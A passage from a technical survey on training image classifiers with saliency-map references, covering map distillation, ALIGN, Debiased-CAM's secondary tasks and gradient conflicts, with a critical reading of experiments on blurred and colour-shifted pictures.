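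The larger risk is that the teacher's map is wrong. If it is brighter on the angler than on the fish, as in the earlier worked example, training will push a student that starts with a correct map to highlight the angler.

Students do copy the kind of map they are given. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used one teacher trained to keep its saliency inside the boxes and another trained to fill them:

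| Network | Share of saliency inside the boxes | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher trained to stay inside | 75.7% | 21.3% |
| Its student, outputs only | 60.1% | 31.6% |
| Its student, outputs and maps | 71.1% | 24.8% |
| Teacher trained to fill the boxes | 65.0% | 49.7% |
| Its student, outputs only | 58.9% | 35.7% |
| Its student, outputs and maps | 60.3% | 45.7% |

Distillation can move a student's saliency maps closer to its teacher's even when the loss has no map term. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) found this in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* by comparing Grad-CAM maps on 5,000 pictures, and it happened whether or not the teacher's maps were right. They also trained a network to classify gender from faces, using data chosen so that it was about equally accurate for every race. When the network learned from a teacher that did poorly on one racial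 group, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on that group than on the others.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student trained to match a biased teacher's outputs can inherit the error even when data are abundant. *Concept Distillation* (2023) transfers directions in the teacher's feature space that represent concepts such as colour. Its students became less accurate as the teacher's training data became more biased.

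A sound teacher doesn't guarantee a sound student either. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of photographs of five kinds of wading bird. Each kind of bird had its own digit in the training pictures, but the digits were random in the test pictures. The teachers were at least 97% accurate on the test pictures, so the digits hardly affected them. A student trained with attention transfer reached 91.3% when there were no digits and 52.0% when every picture had one. In two teacher-student pairs with larger teachers, the students fell to 29.3% and 24.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. One possible reason is that the teacher's layers respond to the digit even though its output doesn't depend on it, in which case the activity map would mark the corner as important.

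Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, removed the shortcut from the teacher's pictures. The original pictures show objects pasted onto scenes, with each class always on the same kind of scene during training. The teacher received copies with random noise in place of the background, while the student received the originals and had to match the teacher's maps or outputs. Zhang and colleagues similarly used the map for the clean picture as the reference for a degraded one.

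| What the student matched | Accuracy, same backgrounds | New backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training on labels) | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| Teacher's outputs | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| Grad-CAM maps | 66.7% | 29.6% | 23.8% |
| Activity maps, as in attention transfer | 83.1% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation maps | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

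Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs until it reaches the pixels. Student models trained to match the resulting maps did almost as well as the teacher, which scored 71.4%. Grad-CAM maps transferred much less to students than the teacher's plain outputs did.

Bassi and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of late-layer maps noted earlier, which is that the network can move background information into cells over the object. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the activity maps came from the same layer and worked far better. It may also matter that Grad-CAM averages the gradients, since many different calculations can then produce the same reference.

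### References without annotation

Vision-language models can produce a reference map from a phrase. *Learning to Look* (2025) gives WeCLIP+ a prompt such as "a photo of a digit" and uses the resulting map as the reference, sometimes after widening it or keeping only its edges. Each class needs one prompt. However, the map shows what the phrase describes, which may only roughly match the location of the useful evidence.

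Hundal and colleagues compared references derived from CLIP, a widely used model of this type, with human-checked outlines. On pictures of pets, the maps of six networks overlapped the animal by 67% to 80% when the networks were trained with outlines, and by 3% to 5% when they were trained with CLIP references. On breast ultrasound images, the ranges were 34% to 43% with outlines and 2% to 3% with CLIP references. The comparison favours the outlines because they are both the training reference and the test standard. An overlap of 3% can also mean that the map highlights a tiny area in the right place.

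Segmentation models divide a picture into regions without information about the classifier's task. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) show pictures of dogs in which Segment Anything, a general segmentation model from Meta, mainly picked out the surroundings. They also tested its masks on trained classifiers by blurring everything outside the mask. On the PASCAL VOC pictures, an ordinary classifier scored 80.0% with the masks and 85.4% on unaltered pictures, so the masks left out useful evidence.

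A network's own maps can also act as references for each other. One method blends two pictures of the same class and penalises any difference between the map for the blend and the blend of the two maps. This loss needs no annotation, but it does not penalise a network that consistently highlights the wrong object, such as the angler in every picture of a fish.

Hong and colleagues combine this consistency term with a learned reference in a method they call ALIGN. A second, small network, the masker, assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The masker's main loss is

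$$L_{\text{mask}} = (d-1)^2, \qquad d = p_y(x\odot M) - p_y(x\odot(1-M))$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, $x\odot M$ is the picture with only the masked region kept, and $x\odot(1-M)$ is the picture with that region removed. The loss is low if the region is enough for a confident prediction and the rest of the picture isn't. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier trains alone for 200 steps, so that the masker has something to learn from. For the next 100 steps the two take turns, and the classifier's explanation loss compares its Grad-CAM map with the latest mask. (*AIM* (2025) instead learns such masks inside the classifier itself.)

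Hong and colleagues tested several references on VLCS, a benchmark of about 25,000 photographs from four older collections. These are the accuracies when training and test pictures came from the same collection:

| Reference map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (consistency term only) | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| Segment Anything masks | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
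| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Learned masks (ALIGN) | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

Segment Anything references gave lower accuracy than no reference on all four collections, although Hong and colleagues write that both they and the brightness references improve on having none. Segment Anything also did worse than pixel brightness, which is unrelated to the task and so works as a control, like the random masks in some experiments with planted shortcuts. The learned masks beat brightness by only 0.01 points on VOC2007, so some of the gain there may come from having any reference at all.

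ALIGN's advantage on unfamiliar pictures depends on the benchmark. When Hong and colleagues trained on one VLCS collection and tested on another, ALIGN was more accurate than all four comparison methods in 8 of 12 cases. On Terra Incognita, a set of wild animal photographs from cameras at fixed locations, it was the most accurate in only 1 of 12 transfers between locations and beat ordinary training in 6. A reference map that isolates the animal should help most on this benchmark, because each camera has its own background.

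Tests that alter the picture also gave mixed results. On all four VLCS collections, the ALIGN classifier lost less confidence than one trained with the consistency term alone when only the highlighted region was kept. But when that region was removed, it lost more confidence than the other classifier on only two of the four, so the classifiers did not consistently come to depend more on what their maps highlighted.

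The method's weak point is that the masker learns from the classifier it is supposed to correct. Suppose after the first 200 steps the classifier gives "fish" a probability of 0.9 from the angler alone and 0.2 with the angler removed. A mask that selects the angler then gives $d = 0.7$ and a loss of 0.09. If the same classifier gives "fish" a probability of 0.4 from the fish alone and 0.85 with the fish removed, a mask that selects the fish gives $d = -0.45$ and a loss of about 2.1. The masker will learn to select the angler, and the explanation loss will then train the classifier to rely on the angler even more.

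## How secondary prediction tasks are added

A secondary task is an extra output that a network learns to predict besides the class label. The outputs share most of the network's layers, so training on the extra one also changes how the network arrives at the label. Debiased-CAM gives a classifier two secondary tasks, reproducing the saliency map of the clean image and estimating how badly the input image is degraded. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) first described the method in *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks* and published a revised version in 2022.

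### The Debiased-CAM procedure

The method uses two networks, and the first one only supplies reference maps for the second:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean, labelled pictures.
2. Run it on the clean training pictures and store its Grad-CAM map of the correct class for each one.
3. Degrade the pictures. For blur, draw a random strength σ between 0 and 33, where σ is the width of the blur filter on pictures scaled to at most 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. For colour, draw a random shift of up to 5,400 kelvin from neutral daylight towards orange or blue.
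4. Train a second classifier on the degraded pictures to predict the label, reproduce the stored map and estimate the blur strength or colour shift.

In their classification experiments, Zhang and colleagues start from Inception v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and retrain only its last two blocks of layers. The earlier layers keep the filters they learned from sharp images, so only the last two blocks can adapt to blur.

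The second classifier's loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \omega_M\,L_{\text{map}} + \omega_b\,L_{\text{level}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy, $L_{\text{map}}$ is the mean squared error between the new map and the stored one, and $L_{\text{level}}$ is the squared error of the estimated degradation level. $\omega_M$ is the explanation weight, and $\omega_b$ is the corresponding weight for the level task. Zhang and colleagues list the three terms separately, one per output, but gradient descent requires a single number, and training software normally sums such a list.

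The two weights matter because the terms have different sizes. Suppose the fish photograph has a blur of 20, the network estimates 17, the cross-entropy is 0.41 and the map error is 0.02. The level error is then 9, and without weights it would make up 95% of the total. Setting $\omega_b$ to 0.01 reduces the level error's contribution to 0.09. For colour, an estimate that is off by 1,000 kelvin gives a squared error of a million unless the program rescales the levels first.

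The map output is unusual for a secondary task because it has no weights of its own. The three fixed Grad-CAM layers described earlier compute it from the classifier's features and gradients. If separate trainable layers produced the map, they could learn to find the fish while the classifier kept using the angler. With fixed layers, the map can only improve if the classifier's own features or score weights change. This doesn't rule out the relocation of background information described earlier.

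Grad-CAM also needs a class to explain, so the network takes a class label as a second input. The label is a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class. The network multiplies this list by the predicted probabilities, which leaves only the chosen class's probability, and differentiates the result. The label enters after the classifier has made its prediction, so supplying the correct label doesn't help the network classify the picture.

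During training, the second input is always the correct class, but in use it is whatever class the user picks. The explanation loss therefore never corrects maps for wrong classes, such as the "dog" map a user would request to see why the network labeled a blurred fish "dog". This is a gap because people checking labels most need the map when the label is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also depart from ordinary Grad-CAM by differentiating the probability of the class instead of its raw score. If the first network gives "fish" a probability of 0.99 on the sharp picture and the second gives it 0.7 on the blurred one, the factor $p(1-p)$ described earlier is about 0.01 for the first network and 0.21 for the second. Two maps with the same shape could then differ about twentyfold in brightness. Unless the program normalises the maps, the squared error between them partly measures the difference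 in the networks' confidence.

After training, the second network needs only the degraded image and a class to explain. The correct label, the clean-image map and the true degradation level are available only during training. Training therefore requires a clean original of every image, which doesn't exist for photographs that were blurred when taken. In practice, this means training on good photographs that have been artificially degraded, and the result may not resemble real blur.

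### Training without access to the clean pictures

Zhang and colleagues also describe a version for private photographs, such as those from a wearable camera. The owner of the sharp pictures trains the first network and computes the maps. The second network then trains on the blurred pictures, the maps, the labels and the blur levels, and never receives a sharp picture in training or in use.

The ordinary procedure draws the blur strength at random from zero upwards, which leaves some pictures almost sharp. For a private version, the owner would have to set a minimum strength.

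The maps may also reveal something about the sharp pictures they come from. Each map shows roughly where the labelled object is, which an outsider may not be able to tell from the blurred copy. Zhang and Lim co-wrote a 2021 paper on attacks that use a model's explanations to help reconstruct its private inputs. Keeping the sharp pictures away from the second network therefore limits what leaks but doesn't guarantee privacy.

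### Why an extra task can help

A label carries little information about a photograph, so many different settings of the weights will reproduce the labels of a training set, including settings that rely on the angler. A map of 8 by 8 cells adds 64 targets per photograph, and many of the settings that fit the labels don't fit the maps. Since both tasks train the same layers, features the network learns for the map are also available for predicting the label.

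This only works if the degraded picture still contains the information needed to predict the clean-image map. If blur had removed every trace of the fish, the network could at best learn from the map task where fish usually are. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that the information is still there, and that the locations in the clean-image map are also useful for classification.

The argument for the level task is less direct. A soft edge in a sharp photograph may be fur or water, while in a blurred photograph it may be the outline of a fin. A network that represents the amount of blur could use it to interpret the edge. Zhang and colleagues write that training on the level improved performance on the other two tasks because the tasks are correlated.

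The two secondary tasks also require different things of the features. The saliency map should look the same at every level of blur, but the network can estimate the blur level only if some of its features change with the blur. It can meet both requirements by keeping the information about blur in feature maps that hardly affect the class, since Grad-CAM gives these almost no weight.

### When the tasks pull in different directions

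Shared layers can also make a secondary task harmful. Let $g$ be the gradient of the label loss with respect to the shared weights, $a$ the gradient of the secondary loss, $\omega$ its weight and $\eta$ the step size. A training step moves the shared weights by $-\eta(g+\omega a)$, and to first order the label loss changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{class}} \approx -\eta\big(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \omega\,\langle g,a\rangle\big)$$

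The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. *TME-ContextNet* (2026), a paper on a model for outlining and classifying cell nuclei, describes the second term as the immediate effect of its secondary task. If the inner product is negative, the secondary task slows progress on the main task.

Suppose the two tasks share two parameters, with a label gradient of (1, 0) and a map gradient of (−0.5, 1). The inner product of these gradients is −0.5. With a weight of 1 on the map loss, the weighted sum of the gradients is (0.5, 1), and the label loss falls half as fast as without the map task. With a weight of 2, the sum is (0, 2), so the label loss stops falling to first order while the map loss continues to fall. With a weight of 3, the label loss rises.

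A secondary task can help early in training and then conflict with the main task later. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single weight $\theta$, a main loss of $(\theta-10)^2$ and a secondary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta=-20$, raising $\theta$ lowers both losses. At $\theta=5$, raising $\theta$ still lowers the main loss but increases the secondary loss.

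Du and colleagues propose computing the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at each step and dropping the secondary gradient from the shared layers whenever the cosine is negative. They prove that training with this rule converges on the main task if the steps are small enough, though it may take longer than training without the secondary task. In the example with two weights, the cosine is about −0.45, so the rule would drop the map gradient.

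They tested the rule by training a network to recognise one ImageNet class, with a second class as the secondary task. The cosine was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, where it was mostly negative. With the dissimilar classes, a network that gave both tasks equal weight was less accurate throughout training than one without the secondary task. A network trained with the rule eventually matched the accuracy of the one without the secondary task, but the rule only began to block the harmful task after about 15,000 steps, partly because the cosine is noisy. With similar classes, all the networks ended up about equally accurate, so the secondary task mainly helped at the start.

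The cosine is a rough guide even without noise. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) interprets a cosine of 0 to mean that the secondary task has no effect on the main task, and a cosine of 1 to mean that it teaches the same features and so adds nothing useful. By this interpretation, the best value is somewhere in between. But a cosine of 0 only rules out an immediate effect. A map gradient of (0, 1) doesn't change the label loss at this step, but it moves the second weight, which may change the label gradient at the next step.

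Rules that protect the label loss have a more serious drawback when the purpose is to remove a shortcut. If hands predict "fish" in the training pictures, the label loss pushes the weight for hands up and the explanation loss pushes it down. Du and colleagues' rule would then switch off the explanation loss. Gradient surgery, another remedy that *TME-ContextNet* mentions, removes only the part of one gradient that opposes the other. It would turn (−0.5, 1) into (0, 1), and the deleted part could be what reduces reliance on the shortcut. The conflict may be milder for degraded pictures, because the label and the map both refer to the fish.

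Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, attribute the poor results of ordinary explanation losses to conflicting gradients, and alternate the classification and explanation losses instead of adding them. They insert a linear "mapping layer" between the convolutional layers and the classifier. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The next step adjusts only the mapping layer, by comparing the features of the full picture after that layer with the features of a copy in which only the relevant region remains.

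In one experiment, networks trained on 100 pictures of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads were tested on plain triangles and circles, which a network can only sort by using head shape. Accuracy averaged 62.3% with labels alone, 60.6% with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and 81.3% with the new method. This is good evidence that the networks had learned the intended cue, since the test doesn't involve a saliency map. It is weaker evidence about the effect of conflicting gradients, because the new method differs from the gradient penalty in its loss, the layers that loss trains and its schedule. Alternating between the two training steps doesn't entirely remove the conflict, because the label step also trains the mapping layer and can undo the other step's changes.

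The classification and explanation losses don't always conflict. When Faruqui and Dubey trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs, using an explanation weight of 0.25, both losses fell together and validation accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. The two gradients may still have conflicted at individual steps, but not enough to stop either loss from falling.

### What the four variants compare

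Zhang and colleagues built four versions of the Debiased-CAM network and named them by two properties. "Single-bias" versions train on one level of degradation, with a separate network for each level, and "multi-bias" versions train on random levels. "Single-task" and "multi-task" refer to how the map loss enters training. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary networks on degraded pictures without any map loss:

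| Network | Levels in training | Map loss | Level task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, single-bias | one | none | no |
| Fine-tuned, multi-bias | many | none | no |
| Debiased, single-bias, single-task | one | sends no gradient | no |
| Debiased, multi-bias, single-task | many | sends no gradient | yes |
| Debiased, single-bias, multi-task | one | trains the weights | no |
| Debiased, multi-bias, multi-task | many | trains the weights | yes |

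The names "single-task" and "multi-task" are misleading, because the multi-bias "single-task" network predicts both the label and the degradation level and so is multi-task in the usual sense. Here, "multi-task" means that the map loss can change the weights. The comparison therefore tests whether training on the map helps at all. It can't show that treating the map as a separate task is better than adding an explanation loss to the classification loss. If training sums the losses, these two approaches are the same, because the map output has no weights of its own.

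The "single-task" results are also puzzling. Zhang and colleagues state that the derivative of this map loss with respect to the weights is zero, so the single-bias, single-task network should behave like the fine-tuned network, which trains on the same pictures without the loss. Yet at the strongest blur on ImageNette, the single-task network's agreement with the clean-image map was 42% higher than the ordinary network's, while the fine-tuned network's was only 21% higher.

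The map loss may still have had some effect on the "single-task" networks. Faruqui and Dubey hold the Grad-CAM channel weights constant in some of their networks, and their explanation loss still trains the features. If the "single-task" networks worked this way, they would have received part of the gradient, and the multi-task networks all of it. Zhang and colleagues stress that the multi-task loss reaches the fully connected layers as well as the last convolutional layer, which would fit this explanation. However, the explanation contradicts their statement that the derivative is zero.

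The map loss could also have influenced which version of the network they kept from each training run. Dembinsky and colleagues, for example, choose the version by the full weighted objective, including the explanation loss. Under this rule, even a map loss that had no effect on training would make versions that happened to have good maps more likely to be kept. Alternatively, the gain could come from chance differences between training runs, which repeating each run with several random starts would reveal.

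The effect of the level task is just as hard to isolate. The four debiased networks train on many levels if they have the level task and on one level otherwise. Comparing the multi-bias, single-task network with the multi-bias fine-tuned network may help, because the fine-tuned network trains on many levels without the level task. If the map loss in the single-task network has no effect, the level task is the only difference between the two. Agreement with the clean-image map at the strongest blur rose by 42% with the level task and 20% without it.

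But the two single-bias networks differ by almost the same amount (42% and 21%), and neither has a level task, so both gains may have the same cause. Retraining the multi-bias, multi-task network with only $\omega_b$ changed, to zero, would settle the question.

### Predicting a nuisance or removing it

The degradation level is a nuisance variable that affects the picture but not the correct label. A level task trains the shared layers to keep information about it, whereas an adversarial head trains them to discard it. The head learns to predict the nuisance variable from the shared features, while the shared layers learn to make that prediction fail.

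Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used an adversarial head to make a network ignore everything outside a mask. They ran each picture through the network twice, once unaltered and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. A discriminator, a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, learned to tell the features of the two versions apart. The main network learned to predict the label and to fool the discriminator. If the two sets of features are indistinguishable, they probably contain little information about the background.

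This kind of training is difficult because each network's target moves as the other improves. Viviano and colleagues updated the discriminator two to ten times as often as the main network, gave it its own learning rate and limited how sharply its output could change. On artificial pictures, the method learned the intended task, but it was much harder to make converge than a simpler loss that penalised the distance between the two sets of features. The simpler loss is also stricter in that it compares each picture with its own shuffled copy, while adversarial training only requires the two collections to be alike as a whole.

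*Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) tries both approaches with one network on kidney tissue. One head predicts the lesion type and another predicts the stain used. The weight on the stain loss can be positive, zero or negative, so that training rewards, ignores or penalises accurate stain predictions. If lesion predictions improve with a positive weight and worsen with a negative one, the network was probably using the stain as a shortcut. If the weight makes no difference, it probably wasn't. The paper's subtitle gives the outcome as "Adversarial Penalties Hurt, Entropy Helps".

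A negative weight can backfire. If there are only two stains, a head that is always wrong has the worst possible accuracy, but its features identify the stain perfectly, because reversing its answer gives the right one. The cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by making the wrong answers more confident. An entropy term typically rewards the head for spreading its probability evenly over the stains, which is closer to the aim of a head that cannot tell the stains apart.

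Whether a network should keep or remove information about a nuisance such as blur depends on how the nuisance relates to the label. Zhang and colleagues choose the degradation level at random for each picture, so blur can't predict "fish" in their training data, and features that represent blur don't create a new shortcut. If most of the fish had been photographed at dusk, training the network to estimate darkness would also make it easier for the network to guess "fish" from the darkness. Removing the information also has a drawback, because a network without information about blur can't adjust how it interprets a soft edge.

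### Segmentation heads

The most common way to add location as a secondary task is a segmentation head, a set of layers that outlines the object. *A multi-task neural network for atypical mitosis recognition under domain shift* (2025) applies this to microscope pictures of dividing cells, where the main task is to decide whether a cell is dividing abnormally. Two further heads mark which pixels belong to the cell and what type each pixel is, using outlines from a segmentation model called NuClick. All three heads share a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and only the classification head remains after training. The paper's reasoning is that learning where the cell is should help the network ignore the background, which varies between tissue types.

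The reasoning is plausible, but a segmentation head constrains the classifier less than an explanation loss does. The shared layers have to contain enough information to outline the cell, but the loss doesn't require the classification head to use it. The network could use one set of feature maps to outline the cell and another to classify it by the surrounding tissue. The outline therefore shouldn't count as an explanation of the label, however accurate it is.

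Medical researchers have also used location labels to counter a known shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube to detect the condition. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained a detector with annotations inside the X-rays to reduce this confounding.

Classification can also shape the features used for segmentation. *Integrating Local Detail and Global Context* (2026) describes a network that outlines and classifies bone tumours from a close-up and a wider view. It adds a small extra classifier to the layers that process the close-up, before they combine with the wider view. This gives those layers a direct signal from the label and discourages features useful only for drawing the outline. With any segmentation head, if the segmentation loss is too strong, the shared layers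 may specialise in outlines at the expense of the diagnosis.

Some methods use a segmentation model without adding a segmentation head. *Learning To Focus* (2026) prompts a frozen segmentation model with words such as "lungs" or "tumor" to produce a mask, and the loss compares the classifier's attention map with this reference map. The loss therefore acts directly on where the classifier attends, and the classifier doesn't have to predict the mask. A segmentation head instead trains the features without constraining which ones the classifier uses.

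Adding more heads doesn't reliably help. *Deep Auxiliary Learning via Bilevel Feature Optimization for Label-Efficient Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares four secondary tasks added to segmentation with only ten labelled pictures: predicting an object's boundary, distances, a saliency map and the edges found by a standard filter. On heart scans, the boundary task alone was better than every combination, and using all four was much worse. On photographs of the retina, all four together were marginally better than the boundary task at outlining the optic disc. A classifier might respond differently, but the result is a reason to test each secondary task separately before combining them. The Debiased-CAM variants don't test the level task separately.

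## Experiments on degraded images

Zhang and colleagues tested Debiased-CAM in five experiments. In each, they degraded ordinary photographs by computer and compared three kinds of network: one trained on clean photographs, one fine-tuned on degraded photographs using only the labels, and Debiased-CAM.

| Task | Pictures | Held back for testing | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ten kinds of object (ImageNette) | 13,395 | 30% | blur |
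| Recognising the activity of someone wearing a camera (NTCIR-12) | 44,902 | 20% | blur |
| Writing captions (COCO) | 123,287 | 33% | blur |
| Recognising activities (NTCIR-12) | 44,902 | 20% | colour shift |
| Recognising weather and light outdoors (Transient Attributes) | 4,584 | 20% | mixing day with night |

The networks all build on Inception v3. Zhang and colleagues measured classification performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which stays informative when some classes are rare. For captions they used BLEU-4, which counts how many four-word sequences in the network's caption also occur in captions written by people. They scored each saliency map by its agreement with the clean-image map. In all five experiments, task performance and map agreement fell as the degradation got stronger, and they fell least for Debiased-CAM.

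### Blur

On ImageNette, the ordinary network had the lowest scores at every blur strength above σ = 8. Zhang and colleagues compare the gain from Debiased-CAM with the gain from fine-tuning, measuring both from the ordinary network on equally blurred pictures. The version trained on a single blur level with a working map loss improved task performance up to 2.33 times as much as fine-tuning did, and agreement with the clean-image map up to 6.03 times as much. If the ordinary network's agreement were 0.40 and fine-tuning raised it to 0.45, a gain six times as large would raise it to 0.70. Such ratios become large whenever fine-tuning hardly helps, and both figures are for the most favourable blur level.

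The version trained on random blur levels did only slightly worse. It is more practical, because one network handles every level and nobody has to know in advance how blurred a picture will be.

The wearable-camera experiment is more realistic because such cameras do produce blurred pictures, although its blur was still artificial. Fine-tuning raised agreement with the clean-image map by less than 44% over the ordinary network, while Debiased-CAM raised it by up to 229%. If the ordinary network's agreement were 0.20, these increases would bring it to at most about 0.29 and 0.66, respectively.

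Zhang and colleagues repeated this experiment with three other networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception, and found the same pattern. Among the four networks, the more accurate ones generally also produced maps closer to the clean-image map, even under strong blur. VGG16, the oldest, did clearly worse on both measures. The three newer networks performed the task similarly well at each blur level, although their maps differed more.

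Captioning gave the weakest results. All the networks wrote poor captions at every blur level, and agreement was low even for the ordinary network at σ = 1, a blur that barely changes the picture. Debiased-CAM improved agreement by up to 224%, but an increase of that size would raise an agreement of 0.05 to only 0.16. Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. Captioning is a harder task, and the captioner writes one word at a time with a recurrent network, so the map's training signal weakens as it passes back through many steps. The result at σ = 1 suggests a third cause. If such a slight blur changes the map a lot, the clean-image map was probably an unstable target.

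### Colour and daylight

For the colour experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 6,600 kelvin, the light of an overcast day, as neutral. They multiplied the red, green and blue values of every pixel by factors that depend on the shift towards orange or blue. A shift towards orange changes the pixel values more than a shift of the same number of kelvin towards blue, and it harmed both the labels and the maps more. The network estimated orange shifts reasonably well and blue ones poorly, while its estimates in the other four experiments were very accurate. Colour shifts changed the maps much less than blur did.

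Fine-tuning on the shifted images barely changed task performance, but it made the maps agree less with the clean-image maps than the ordinary network's did. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the shifted images were too similar to the originals to teach the network anything new about the labels, yet training on them still degraded the maps. This can happen because many settings of the weights fit the labels equally well, and the label loss does not penalize changes in the maps.

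The agreement measure also favours the ordinary network, because that network produced the reference maps. Its agreement is exactly 1 on an unshifted picture, whatever the quality of its map, and will stay close to 1 under a weak colour shift. A fine-tuned network that had learned to rely on an equally good part of the picture would score lower. The finding therefore shows that fine-tuning changed the maps, but showing that it made them worse would require a comparison with outlines drawn by people. The ordinary network's advantage matters less under strong blur, because its own maps then differ so much from the reference maps.

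Debiased-CAM did better than the ordinary network on both scores. The version trained on random shifts in both directions also did better on unshifted pictures, probably because training on varied colours makes a network rely less on exact shades.

The last experiment used photographs that fixed cameras took of the same scenes at different times. The network had to decide which of four attributes, such as "snowy" and "sunny", applied to a scene. The collection contained very bright and very dark pictures but few in between, so Zhang and colleagues mixed them:

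$$I_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\rho)\,I_{\text{day}} + \rho\,I_{\text{night}}$$

A pixel with a value of 200 by day and 20 by night becomes 110 at $\rho = 0.5$. As $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1, every network's maps moved away from the daytime map, and Debiased-CAM's maps moved least.

This degradation differs from blur in two ways. At $\rho = 1$ the picture is a separate photograph that contains nothing of the daytime one, so the network can only learn to highlight the part of the scene that mattered by day, not recover lost detail. Darkness can also change the correct answer, since a street that is sunny by day is not sunny at midnight. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of whether saliency maps carry over between lighting conditions than of whether the network can handle damaged images.

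### Information left in a degraded picture

Debiased-CAM brought the saliency maps closer to their clean-image versions on images outside its training data, and task performance also rose. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that a degraded image keeps enough information to locate the object, and that the location helps in predicting the label.

The evidence that location information survives is strong for blur, with two qualifications. First, photographers tend to centre the subject, so a network can achieve some agreement by highlighting the middle of every picture. Using each class's average clean-image map as the prediction for every picture of that class would show how much agreement is possible without examining individual pictures. Second, the wearable camera took pictures at regular intervals, and consecutive ones can be nearly identical. If such pictures were split between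 the training and test sets, the network could partly reproduce memorized maps instead of inferring them.

The claim that location helps the model predict the label needs a different control. Adding the map loss improved task performance, but an extra loss can help for reasons unrelated to the content of the maps. In the VLCS experiments described earlier, references made from pixel brightness raised accuracy on one of four collections almost as much as learned masks did. Training Debiased-CAM on clean-image maps shuffled between pictures of the same class would test whether the right locations matter.

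### The clean-image map as target and yardstick

Zhang and colleagues assume that the ordinary network's maps for clean pictures are correct. They write that people should verify this, but none of the five experiments does. If the clean-image map for a tench highlights the angler's fingers, a network that reproduces that map exactly from a blurred picture gets a perfect score.

The explanation loss and the score both compare the new map with the clean-image map. A higher score on new pictures therefore shows that the training generalised. It doesn't show that the network now uses the fish, because information about the angler can still move into the cells over the fish. None of the experiments tested fidelity, for example by painting out the fish in a blurred picture to see whether the label changed. Task performance is better evidence of a change inside the network, since the map loss doesn't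 train it directly, but it can't show which part of the picture the improvement came from.

The stability of a classifier's saliency maps can also depend on the method used to produce them. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how far the maps of three chest X-ray classifiers moved during fine-tuning, using 2,430 X-rays that all three classified correctly before and after. Under LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201 led by 0.690 to 0.643. The study covered fine-tuning, not image degradation, but its result is a reason to doubt that maps made stable under Grad-CAM will look stable under another method.

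### How other explanations respond to corruption

Zhang and colleagues tested further degradations in pilot studies. Snow, fog and frost changed the saliency maps moderately, Gaussian noise and compression artefacts changed them a little, and adjustments to brightness or contrast hardly changed them.

Noise is not always so harmless. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) examines classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then predict the label from those scores, so that the ranked list serves as the explanation. In one set of results, the rank correlation between the lists for the clean and the corrupted picture looked like this:

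| Corruption | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Compression | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.51 |

Even mild corruption reordered the lists, and at the strongest level, noise was the most damaging of the four types of corruption. The results may differ from those of the pilot studies because of the strength of the noise or the kind of explanation. A Grad-CAM map is so coarse that it can stay the same while the underlying features change.

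Saliency maps that change little under noise can be less faithful to the classifier than maps that change more. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) ranks eight ways of turning program files into images for a classifier, both by how stable the Grad-CAM maps are under noise and by how faithful they are. The two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other, and the method with the most faithful maps came seventh for stability. The reversal may not hold for photographs, which are unlike malware images. In either case, though, if noise changes what a classifier uses, a faithful map has to change too.

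### Aligning maps to make a network more robust

The closest successor to Debiased-CAM is *AR2* (2025), cited earlier for its observation that corruption shifts and fragments saliency maps. Zhang, Wang and Zhao start from a trained network and keep a frozen copy as the reference. They then alternate between two steps. The first trains the convolutional layers so that the maps for the clean and corrupted images both match the frozen copy's map for the clean image. The second is ordinary training on the labels.

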